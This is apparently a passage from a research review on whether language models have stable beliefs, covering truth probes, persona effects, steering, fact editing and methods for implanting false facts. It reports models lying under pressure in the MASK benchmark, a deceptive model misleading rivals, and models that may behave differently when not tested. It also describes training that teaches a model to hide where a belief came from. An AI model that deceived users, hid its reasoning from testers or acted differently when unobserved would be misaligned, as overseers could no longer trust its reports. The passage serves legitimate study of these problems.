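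The order of the three lifts is more reliable than their sizes. Elsewhere, the paper describes the +0.12 as the difference between the lifts for accepted and rejected falsehoods, measured at layer 30. At layer 56, where the researchers took their readings from the misaligned model, this difference was +0.20. They trained the original probe on plain text without a chat format. In a chat, it ranked true statements above false ones at layer 56, with an AUROC of 0.92, but it did no better than chance between layers 24 and 30, which casts doubt on the results from layer 30.

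The readout and the behaviour did not always change together either. The misaligned models often defended false claims about ordinary facts, for which Llama's readout had barely moved (+0.01). Models with ordinary training in character showed a weak positive link between the two. They defended about 7% of claims whose readout was one standard deviation below average and 27% of those one standard deviation above.

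### Why the results differ

The topic may explain much of the difference between the two studies' results. Lampinen and colleagues found reversals only for questions about what the model had just been discussing. Sturgeon and colleagues' prompts and training examples contained a lot about who Darwin was, but probably little about the aether. All 15 characters trained on answers to the same 300 questions, including whether people can truly change and which smell brings back memories. The statement about the aether may therefore be more like the general science questions put to Gemma, for which the readouts also stayed stable.

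The probes were also applied to different parts of the conversation. Gemma's embeddings came from a "Yes" or "No" in the model's own turn, spoken by the character. Sturgeon and colleagues put each statement in the user's turn, so the character had not said it. But they report that moving the statements into the model's turn made no significant difference, so the speaker alone is unlikely to explain the conflict. Poulis and colleagues found that asking a model to judge whether something is correct can change its truth directions, so a one-word answer to a question may still differ from a complete statement.

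Gemma's probe could have been detecting either truth or the speaker's belief. Its training data separated truth from the expected answer but not from the speaker's belief, because on opposite day the speaker knows the right answer and deliberately gives the wrong one. In the chakras conversation, the character seems to mean what it says. A probe that detected the speaker's belief would therefore be right about every opposite-day example and still reverse in the chakras conversation.

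Ying and colleagues similarly told Llama 3.3 70B to pretend to be a dishonest person. In this setting they labelled true statements as lies, because such statements broke the pretence. A probe that tracked the facts would therefore have an AUROC near 0, and one that followed the pretence would have an AUROC near 1. Probes trained on ordinary statements scored about 0.55, so they tracked neither. A probe trained on all the data, including these labels, did well. Embeddings can thus contain a direction that follows a pretence, though Lampinen and colleagues also found one that still tracks the facts on opposite day. A probe can find either direction, depending on the labels used to train it.

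Size is unlikely to explain why Llama's readout was more stable, because the reversals in Gemma grew stronger with size. The model family might matter, but neither team ran the other's test on its own models. Lampinen and colleagues also tested Qwen3 14B, and its directions reversed on opposite day. They could not use it for the conversation about consciousness because it answered only 52% of those questions correctly even with no earlier text.

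### An experiment that could separate the explanations

One experiment could test these explanations together by using the same claims throughout and varying four things:

| What varies | Settings |
|---|---|
| The claim | Asserted earlier in the conversation; on the same topic but never mentioned; unrelated |
| The framing | The model asserts it as its own view; a named character asserts it; it is true in a story |
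| The position read | "Yes" or "No"; the end of a statement in the model's turn; the end of a statement in the user's turn |
| The probe's training | Plain statements; these plus opposite day; these plus other conversations in which the speaker sincerely asserts falsehoods |

This gives 81 combinations for each model, a few of them redundant. None requires changing the model's weights, so running the experiment on both Gemma 3 27B and Llama 3.3 70B would take fairly little compute. The researchers would freeze each probe after training and test it only on new conversations. They would also record the model's answers, both in character and after asking it to drop the role.

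If readouts reversed at "Yes" and "No" but not at the ends of statements, the position of the readout would explain the conflict. If they reversed everywhere, but only for claims that the model had asserted, the topic would explain it. A probe trained on other conversations might also stay correct where the others reversed, which would mean that a stable direction existed and the earlier probes had not captured it.

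The sceptics' case would be strongest if no probe stayed correct but the model answered correctly as soon as someone asked it to drop the role. That would mean the information had survived in a form that none of the probes could detect. If the model still answered incorrectly, the simplest explanation would be that its judgement had changed.

### Methods that assume fixed meanings

Sparse autoencoders face a similar problem, since researchers who use them usually assume that a direction means the same thing throughout a text. The penalty that keeps most features switched off is a sum of separate penalties for each token. *Priors in Time* (Lubana, Rager and colleagues, 2025) shows that using this sum amounts to assuming that the features active at one token are independent of those at other tokens, and that about as many are needed late in a text as early on.

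Embeddings fit neither assumption. In the two models studied, the number of dimensions that embeddings effectively filled grew steadily through a text. The embeddings of the previous 500 tokens could also account for up to 80% of the variation in a token's embedding, whereas 500 random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space would account for only about 12%. An autoencoder with a fixed limit on active features may therefore miss more as a conversation gets longer, even if the model's judgement stays the same.

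Lubana and colleagues propose splitting each embedding into two perpendicular parts:

embedding = what earlier embeddings predict + what is new at this token

The predictable part changes slowly. In tests, it followed the events of a story and the alternation between user and assistant in a dialogue. This suggests that much of the change in embeddings follows a pattern that a suitable method can use. Because a persona lasts for many tokens, the slow part would also be a natural place to look for one.

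### The model or the character

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, argue that a chatbot's apparent beliefs belong to the characters it plays. In their example, a chatbot asked to think of an object for a game of 20 questions does not choose one. It gives answers that fit its earlier answers, and if the final reveal is regenerated, it may name a different object. Similarly, they argue, it maintains a range of characters that fit the conversation so far instead of committing to one. In their view, the model itself, which they call the simulator, has no beliefs.

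Their example is a chatbot whose training ended before Argentina won the 2022 World Cup, so it claims that France are the champions. On their view, the model is playing a knowledgeable person from before that win who believes this, and does not believe it itself. If so, a truth probe could read at most a character's belief, and we should expect its readout to change when the conversation brings in a new character.

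Shanahan and colleagues limit the argument mainly to base models, which have learned only to predict text. They say further training may blur the distinction between the simulator and its characters. Both Gemma and Llama had such training before these experiments. Shanahan and colleagues also admit that a chatbot could commit to an object in 20 questions by writing it down in hidden notes.

Andreas reaches a similar view in *Language Models as Agent Models*, but argues that the model represents the characters' beliefs internally. Andreas imagined an encyclopedia with three types of author. Some believe one set of propositions, some believe another, and the rest believe both sets, even where they conflict. Each article has one author and consists of ten propositions. Andreas trained a small model on 10,000 such articles without author labels. A linear probe on the model's internal state partway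 through an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. When Andreas set the model's starting state to the average for the first type, 89% of the articles it then generated contained only propositions that type believed.

Andreas concludes that a model trained on authors who disagree has no beliefs as a whole, and that only the authors it represents in a given context have beliefs. This is clearly right for the model trained on the encyclopedia, because its training text contained only what each author believed about the world.

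Real authors disagree too, but they live in the same world, so a model needs much of the same information to imitate any of them. Andreas describes a study of questions to which the most common answer on the internet is wrong. A model answered about 38% of them truthfully with an ordinary prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts revealed the answers. The model must therefore have had much of the relevant information in its weights already, and the character affected whether the model used it in its answers. This is a reason to attribute stored beliefs to the model even if each active judgement belongs to a character.

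An actor who plays Darwin does not come to believe in the aether. If a model is like an actor, a good probe should give the same readout for the claim that the aether exists in every role the model plays. If Shanahan and colleagues are right that a model is only a simulator, there is no underlying judgement for the probe to find. Llama behaved more like an actor on claims it had not been discussing, whereas Gemma's readout shifted to match the role on claims it had just been defending.

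A model may also represent both points of view at once. Sturgeon and colleagues trained another probe to separate the falsehoods a character would accept from those it would reject. The probe was 95% accurate, and its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction (cosine −0.003). However, the probe may have picked up a difference in style, since discarded scientific theories read differently from invented errors.

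### When a change counts as instability

Whether a change counts as instability depends on who holds the belief. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, consider which entity would be the mind if a language model had one. Their main candidates are a single running instance of the model, a persona within one instance, and a persona that belongs to the model more generally. Opposite readouts in two conversations are a contradiction if the model is the believer, but are more like a disagreement between two people if each conversation has its own persona that holds the belief.

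If we assumed a new believer every time a readout changed, no experiment could show that a belief was unstable, so we need a way to identify a persona independently of its beliefs. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) describes a direction linked to the default helpful-assistant persona, and finds that some natural conversations gradually move a model away from it. Researchers could check whether truth readouts reverse only when a conversation also moves the model along this direction. A reversal without that movement would be much better evidence of an unstable belief.

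Beliefs can also change without any other speaker. Smolin and Wilder let models reason for a while and then continued the same text in several separate runs. They compared the beliefs they inferred from the models' answers in these runs and found that beliefs changed meaningfully during the reasoning. They conclude that it is sometimes useful to attribute a belief to one instance rather than to the model. Some of these changes may be improvements, since reasoning is often meant to correct a first impression.

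Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, measured changes in models' stated beliefs. They asked a question, had the model debate or read about the subject, and then asked again. After ten rounds of debate about moral dilemmas and safety questions, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 54.7% of cases and Claude 4 Sonnet in 24.9%. After reading political texts from the opposing side, Grok 4 changed 27.2% of its answers. The models' choices of action also changed, in 40.6% of cases for GPT-5, 40.0% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 23.3% for Grok 4.

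Random variation between answers does not fully explain these changes, because GPT-5 changed only 1.7% of its political answers after doing its own web research. But a good argument about a moral dilemma is a reason to reconsider, and Geng and colleagues chose safety questions on which two models had given opposite responses, so many of the cases were probably borderline. They did not look at embeddings, so we don't know whether the models changed their judgement or took on the role of someone who gives way in a debate. Researchers could repeat the experiment with factual questions and apply a frozen truth probe before and after each debate to see whether the readout changes with the answer.

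## Whether these states guide what the model does

A successful probe shows that an embedding contains information about truth, but that information is a belief-like state only if the model uses it. When the probe's readout and the model's answer change together, the state that the probe reads may have produced the answer, or something else may have changed both.

### Information, misrepresentation and use

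In 2023, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding proposed three criteria for deciding whether a pattern of activity in a language model represents a property, such as whether a noun is plural. As Herrmann and Levinstein summarise them, the pattern must carry information about the property and be able, in principle, to misrepresent it, and the model must use the pattern in the right way to perform its task.

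The information criterion is easy to meet. Goldstein and Levinstein mention that smoke carries information about fire and thermometers carry information about temperature, though neither has beliefs. A probe that separates true statements from false ones shows that embeddings carry information about truth in the same sense.

Beliefs can also be wrong, whereas on the philosopher Fred Dretske's account, a state can carry the information that there is a fire only if there is one. Herrmann and Levinstein think representations of truth need no separate criterion for error, because a mechanism that marks sentences as true can mark the wrong ones. *Representation in large language models* (2025) drops the criterion for a different reason. Harding wanted misrepresentation to explain a system's failures, as representation explains its successes. The paper argues that neither representation nor misrepresentation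 explains anything alone. For example, a false belief about when a train leaves makes people miss it only if they planned to catch it.

The same paper objects that Harding's criteria are relative to a task. This matters because a belief that it is raining should affect a model's advice about picnics and driving as well as umbrellas.

### Steering towards truth

Steering is the usual way to test whether a model uses such a state, and Li and colleagues applied it to truthfulness in 2023. Wang and Veitch (2025) describe Li and colleagues' method in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* and repeat it on Alpaca-7B, an early model with 32 layers of 32 attention heads each.

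The method trains a probe on the output of each attention head to tell true answers from false ones, using questions that invite common misconceptions. It then selects the 16 heads with the most accurate probes. As the model writes, the method adds a fixed vector to each selected head's output: the head's average output for true answers minus its average for false ones. Li and colleagues found that the model's answers became more truthful and stayed informative, which matters because a model can avoid falsehoods by declining to answer. When Wang and Veitch applied the method to 16 random heads, it often had no noticeable effect.

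Wang and Veitch's next experiments cast doubt on what the earlier results had suggested, that the model kept its representation of truth in a few heads. They replaced the average difference with an edit trained to make true answers more probable and false ones less so. At the 16 selected heads, this edit worked about as well as training that could change the contributions of all the heads, but it often worked just as well at 16 random heads. They also tried 24 heads one at a time and found five where a trained edit was equally effective, although none of the five had an accurate probe.

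An edit can thus produce the right output through a route unrelated to how the model normally handles truth. At a single head, Wang and Veitch's edit has this form:

addition to the embedding = (a·o) W b

Here o is the combined output of all 32 heads in the layer (4,096 numbers), and W is the model's own matrix for the chosen head. Training adjusts the 128 numbers in b, which set the direction of the addition, and the 4,096 numbers in a, which set its strength. Because the strength depends on every head in the layer, the edit can pick up information about truth from heads other than the one it changes, which makes it more like a new component than a test of an existing one.

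Wang and Veitch conclude that successful edits provide little or no evidence of where a model encodes a behaviour. This matters less for Marks and Tegmark's interventions, because they computed their truth direction from labelled statements rather than fitting it to the answers they wanted. A more convincing test would change the apparent truth of one claim and check what the model then concludes, as in the umbrella example. Schouten and colleagues came close to this when they pushed premises towards falsity, but they measured the effect on readouts, not on answers.

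Since 2025, interventions have had mixed results. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) compared a model's embeddings under instructions to be honest and to be dishonest, then trained the model to shift its embeddings in the honest direction. When the models were pressured to lie, this training raised honesty scores by 6.6% in Llama-2-7B and 13.1% in Llama-2-13B. An instruction to be honest, on its own, raised them by 12.2% and 8.8%. The training probably affects whether a model says what it believes more than it affects the beliefs themselves.

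Truth directions in newer models have had small or irregular effects. Ying and colleagues changed the odds of a right answer by only a few percent, and the direction Lampinen and colleagues used for steering had opposite effects in two conversations. Jayabahu's attempt to make a deceptive model tell rivals the truth almost always failed. Yet the model reliably gave rivals the opposite of the flag's value, so it must have used that value. The failure shows only that the model's answer did not depend on the direction Jayabahu changed.

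### Facts stored in the weights

Steering an embedding tests a judgement the model makes while processing one text. A lasting belief would have to be in the weights, where researchers have tried to find and replace individual facts.

In 2022, Meng and colleagues introduced causal tracing. Suppose a model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". The experimenter adds noise to the embeddings of "The Eiffel Tower" until the model stops answering "Paris", then restores the original embeddings one at a time. If restoring one makes the model answer "Paris" again, that embedding presumably carries the fact. The results pointed to the small neural networks in the middle layers.

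Researchers can then edit a matrix W in one of these networks as if it were a lookup table. The key k is the pattern that the network produces for the Eiffel Tower, and the value Wk is what the matrix returns for it. To replace this value with a new one, v, that leads to "Rome", a simple version of the edit is:

W(new) = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ / |k|²

Multiplying the new matrix by k gives exactly v. For another key k′, the edit adds (v − Wk) multiplied by k·k′/|k|². The output for a perpendicular key therefore doesn't change, so the model can learn that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome without changing where it places the Colosseum. But if a different sentence changes the tower's key so that the ratio is only 0.6, the edit adds only 60% of the intended change. The sceptics' premise about context matters in practice, because a stored fact has an effect only when the embedding in the new context still resembles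 the key.

The success of such edits does not confirm that tracing found where facts are stored. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) found that one can also change a fact by editing layers other than those where tracing locates it. The tracing results did not help identify the best layer to edit. In one variant of the task, they were somewhat related to editing success, but the choice of layer predicted it far better.

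However, a belief does not need to be stored in one specific place, as Egan's reply to Ramsey, Stich and Garon suggests. Researchers can test for a stored belief by changing what the model has learned and seeing how far the effects spread.

### Implanting false facts

In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) ran such a test with 24 false facts, mostly in Llama 3.3 70B. For each fact, they wrote a detailed description of a world in which it was true. They compared three ways of getting the model to accept the facts.

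One method was a persuasive system prompt, the best of 20 that another model had written. Another was AlphaEdit, which was developed from the matrix edits described above. The third was synthetic document finetuning, which trains the model on invented articles, textbook passages and other documents that treat the fact as true. The training used 40,000 such documents for each fact, about 20 million tokens, mixed with an equal number of ordinary web pages. Without the web pages and a marker at the start of each invented document, the model tended to mention the fact in unrelated conversations.

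The facts ranged from plausible to absurd:

| Type of fact | Example |
|---|---|
| Event after the model's training data ends | Indonesia withdrew its application to join BRICS in January 2025 |
| Event before the training data ends | Dustin Johnson rejected a move to LIV Golf in 2022 |
| Subtle falsehood | Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane |
| Egregious falsehood | Gravity follows an inverse cube law |

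To test generality, the researchers gave the model tasks that involved the false fact only indirectly. If the model had learned that cakes bake at 450°F instead of the usual 350°F, they might ask it to program a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery, or estimate the bakery's maintenance budget. Hotter ovens wear out sooner, so the false fact should raise the estimate. Another model judged whether each response fit the false fact or the true one better.

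To test robustness, researchers told the model that it had just learned something false and should answer from common sense. They also asked it to find errors in text that relied on the fact it had learned, and had another model argue against that fact for four turns.

| Test | Persuasive prompt | AlphaEdit | Synthetic documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the fact in related tasks | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
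| Keeps to the fact when challenged | Often gives way | Fails | Mostly |
| Ordinary truth probe classifies the false fact as true | Mostly | Rarely | Mostly |
| Stricter probe cannot tell it from genuine knowledge | No | No | Only for the most plausible facts |

One false fact was that Kansas voters had approved an amendment removing abortion rights in 2022, when they had actually rejected it. After being warned that it had learned something false, the model trained on documents still said the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%, while the prompted model said voters had defeated it.

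Longer reasoning made little difference either. Slocum and colleagues gave Qwen3-32B up to about 1,200 tokens to examine its beliefs, and it changed its position during its reasoning in at most 10% of cases. In one case, its reasoning covered both baking temperatures and described 350°F as the common advice, but its answer was still 450°F.

The beliefs also carried over to other languages. All the training documents were in English, but the model gave answers that matched the false facts just as often in Spanish, Russian, Arabic and Korean. Versions of a question in different languages share few tokens, so their initial embeddings are almost entirely different. Something in the weights still led the model to the same answer, as one would expect of a stored belief.

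AlphaEdit's poor results may be partly due to the task. AlphaEdit was designed to replace one short item with another, so Slocum and colleagues had to break their descriptions into many single-sentence edits. They found that long phrases caused problems because the embedding at the end of a subject also reflects the words before it, so the edit attached the new fact to the phrasing as well as the subject. Making more edits for each fact did not consistently help.

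### Facts that resist

Egregious falsehoods were much harder to implant. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a passage that stated it. This is like the case of Geraldine, whose judgement about her son depends on the situation. The probability that the original model assigned to each falsehood predicted how well Slocum and colleagues could implant it, explaining about 60% of the variation on most tests.

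This resistance is also evidence of stability. The model's original belief about gravity partly survived 20 million tokens of text contradicting it, presumably because so much else it had learned depends on that law. An isolated stored sentence would have been easy to overwrite. Leitgeb's theory describes a similar kind of stability.

Evidence could still change the implanted beliefs. When a simulated web search returned a detailed account of the truth, models trained on false documents often accepted it. The original model also accepted the falsehood when a search supported it, so search results could override genuine knowledge much as they overrode implanted beliefs.

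Implanting one belief can affect others. According to the forum post *What happens when you train models on false facts*, training a model on false facts makes true and false statements in general harder to distinguish with a linear probe. Beliefs implanted this way are therefore only roughly separate from one another in Ramsey, Stich and Garon's sense.

### Belief or pretence

These results could also mean that the model merely accepted the false fact, in Friedman and Duede's sense, without believing it. Slocum and colleagues tested a similar possibility by comparing their trained models with the original model when it was told to pretend. Both gave answers that fitted the false facts on ordinary questions. But when a false answer would cause real harm, the pretending model abandoned subtle falsehoods and false past events much more often than the trained models did. This is good evidence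 that the trained models were not merely pretending.

How a model learns a falsehood also affects whether it comes to believe it. Labelling every training document as false weakened only the egregious beliefs. When the model was instead trained on conversations in which it had instructions to pretend, it held no false belief once those instructions were gone. Slocum and colleagues suggest that the model treated the falsehoods as part of a role and kept its usual judgement.

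### What probes read in an implanted belief

For the first internal test, the researchers trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 general-knowledge questions and applied it at layer 35. They counted a false fact as successfully implanted if the probe classified it as true and the original true statement as false. Both prompting and document training usually succeeded by this measure, except with egregious falsehoods.

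The result for prompting poses a problem for reading beliefs from embeddings, because the probe classified the false facts as true even though prompted models soon gave them up under challenge. Chalmers's distinction between active judgements and lasting beliefs offers one explanation. A prompt does not change the weights, so it could change the model's judgement at that moment without changing the belief it falls back on. The probe might also have detected what the prompt asserted. In either case, the probe's output did not indicate how long the belief would last.

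For a stricter test, the researchers implanted 20 false and 20 true facts in Llama 3.1 8B and added 20 subjects they had implanted nothing about. They trained each probe on 59 of these 60 subjects, labelled by what was actually true, and tested it on the remaining one. This method searches for any direction that separates implanted falsehoods from genuine knowledge. The probes identified most of the falsehoods, but missed all the false events dated after the training data ends and three of the five dated before.

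A probe may detect a falsehood even if the model believes it. The invented documents contained unusually many words expressing surprise, and Slocum and colleagues suspect that the probe used traces of this. People can likewise tell what they learned at school from what they read yesterday while believing both. If a linear probe finds no difference, a more complex one still might.

Steering can mislead in a similar way. Slocum and colleagues computed how training had shifted Qwen3-1.7B's average embedding of unrelated web text, then pushed the trained model's embeddings further in that direction. The model wrote text resembling the training documents. The push may have made the topic more prominent without affecting whether the model took the false fact to be true, so more mentions of the fact wouldn't be enough to show that the belief had strengthened.

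### False facts supplied in the prompt

In *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to combine the convenience of prompting with the depth of belief that comes from training on documents. They trained Qwen3-8B on documents about thousands of false facts. Each document began with a special tag containing a short statement of its false fact. They then put a new false fact in the tag and asked the model about it.

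A response counted as belief if it relied on the fact without citing the tag or the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate was 0.09 for the original model, which usually identified where the fact came from. The rate rose to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000. The new model came close to models trained on each fact separately when reasoning about consequences and making rough estimates, except for events after the training data ended. It was more likely to give in when a user twice insisted that reliable sources contradicted the fact.

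They used the J-lens to count how often words such as "false" and "mistaken" appeared in the model's middle layers. When the tag contained a false fact, these words appeared often in the original model but rarely in the newly trained one. So the original model apparently represented the fact as false, whereas the ordinary probe in the earlier study had classified most prompted falsehoods as true. The two studies used different models, and Slocum and colleagues' prompts argued for the fact while the tag only stated it, so we can't tell whether the methods themselves disagree.

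A low count means only that one sign of disbelief is absent, which is weaker evidence than a sign of belief. In a further stage, the researchers rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the tag, and its measured belief rose again. They are cautious about this behavioural result too, because the training could teach a model to hide where it got the fact without making it believe the fact any more strongly.

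Their results also bear on how separate implanted beliefs are from a model's other knowledge. Models trained on a single false fact lost some of their ability to tell real things from fictional ones, such as Hogwarts or an invented river. The model trained on many facts with tags kept most of that ability, possibly because it had learned to rely on a false fact only when the tag supplied it.

### Consistency in ordinary answers

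The MASK benchmark uses only a model's answers to check what it already believes, rather than what it can come to believe through implanted facts. Ren and colleagues ask the model about a proposition three times under neutral conditions. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions about related details. They attribute a belief to the model only if all the answers agree, whether or not the belief is true.

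A model that answered five yes-or-no questions by tossing a coin would pass 2 × (1/2)⁵, or about 6%, of the time. If each answer independently had a 95% chance of matching the model's usual view, the model would pass about 77% of the time. Ren and colleagues found that larger models pass more often, which counts against the idea that language models' apparent beliefs are an accident of wording. However, five neutral questions are a much milder test than four turns of hostile argument.

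The researchers then pressured the models to say something false, for example by asking for a misleading press statement. The share of cases in which a model contradicted its own stated beliefs ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. Models trained with more computing power were more accurate but tended to be less honest. When the researchers removed the pressure and asked GPT-4o whether it had lied, its answers matched the benchmark's classification 83.6% of the time. A model can therefore change what it says without changing its belief, and further questions can sometimes reveal this without a probe.

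### Establishing belief from behaviour alone

Herrmann and Levinstein doubt that we could find stable beliefs in a language model if we couldn't read its embeddings. We can learn which of two events a person thinks more likely by letting them choose between a dollar if the first happens and a dollar if the second does, but a model has no use for the dollar. Sutradhar and Roger similarly argue that behaviour can't distinguish a model that believes a fact from one that has learned to act as if it were true.

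However, behaviour can rule out many alternatives to belief. A model that only repeated a memorised phrase would not give a higher estimate for oven repairs or the same answer in Korean. Scenarios with real harm can partly substitute for a bet, because a model trained to avoid harm is more likely to drop a pretence that would cause it. Tests like those of Wu and colleagues can also measure stability from a model's answers alone.

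The remaining alternative is a model that goes along with a falsehood in every situation anyone thinks to test. Training that rewards hiding a fact's source makes such a model more likely, so after that training, good results on the rewarded behaviour are weaker evidence of belief. If the model kept to the falsehood in all possible situations, including its private reasoning, it would be hard to deny on Schwitzgebel's account that the model believed the falsehood, at least in the sense of belief*. Someone who thinks belief requires an inner representation could still deny this.

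Testers see a model in only some situations, and it may act differently when its input doesn't look like a test. A readout that detected this difference in advance would be valuable. But researchers would first have to check that it predicts behaviour, because in Slocum and colleagues' experiments the challenges separated the prompted models from the trained ones, while the ordinary truth probe did not.
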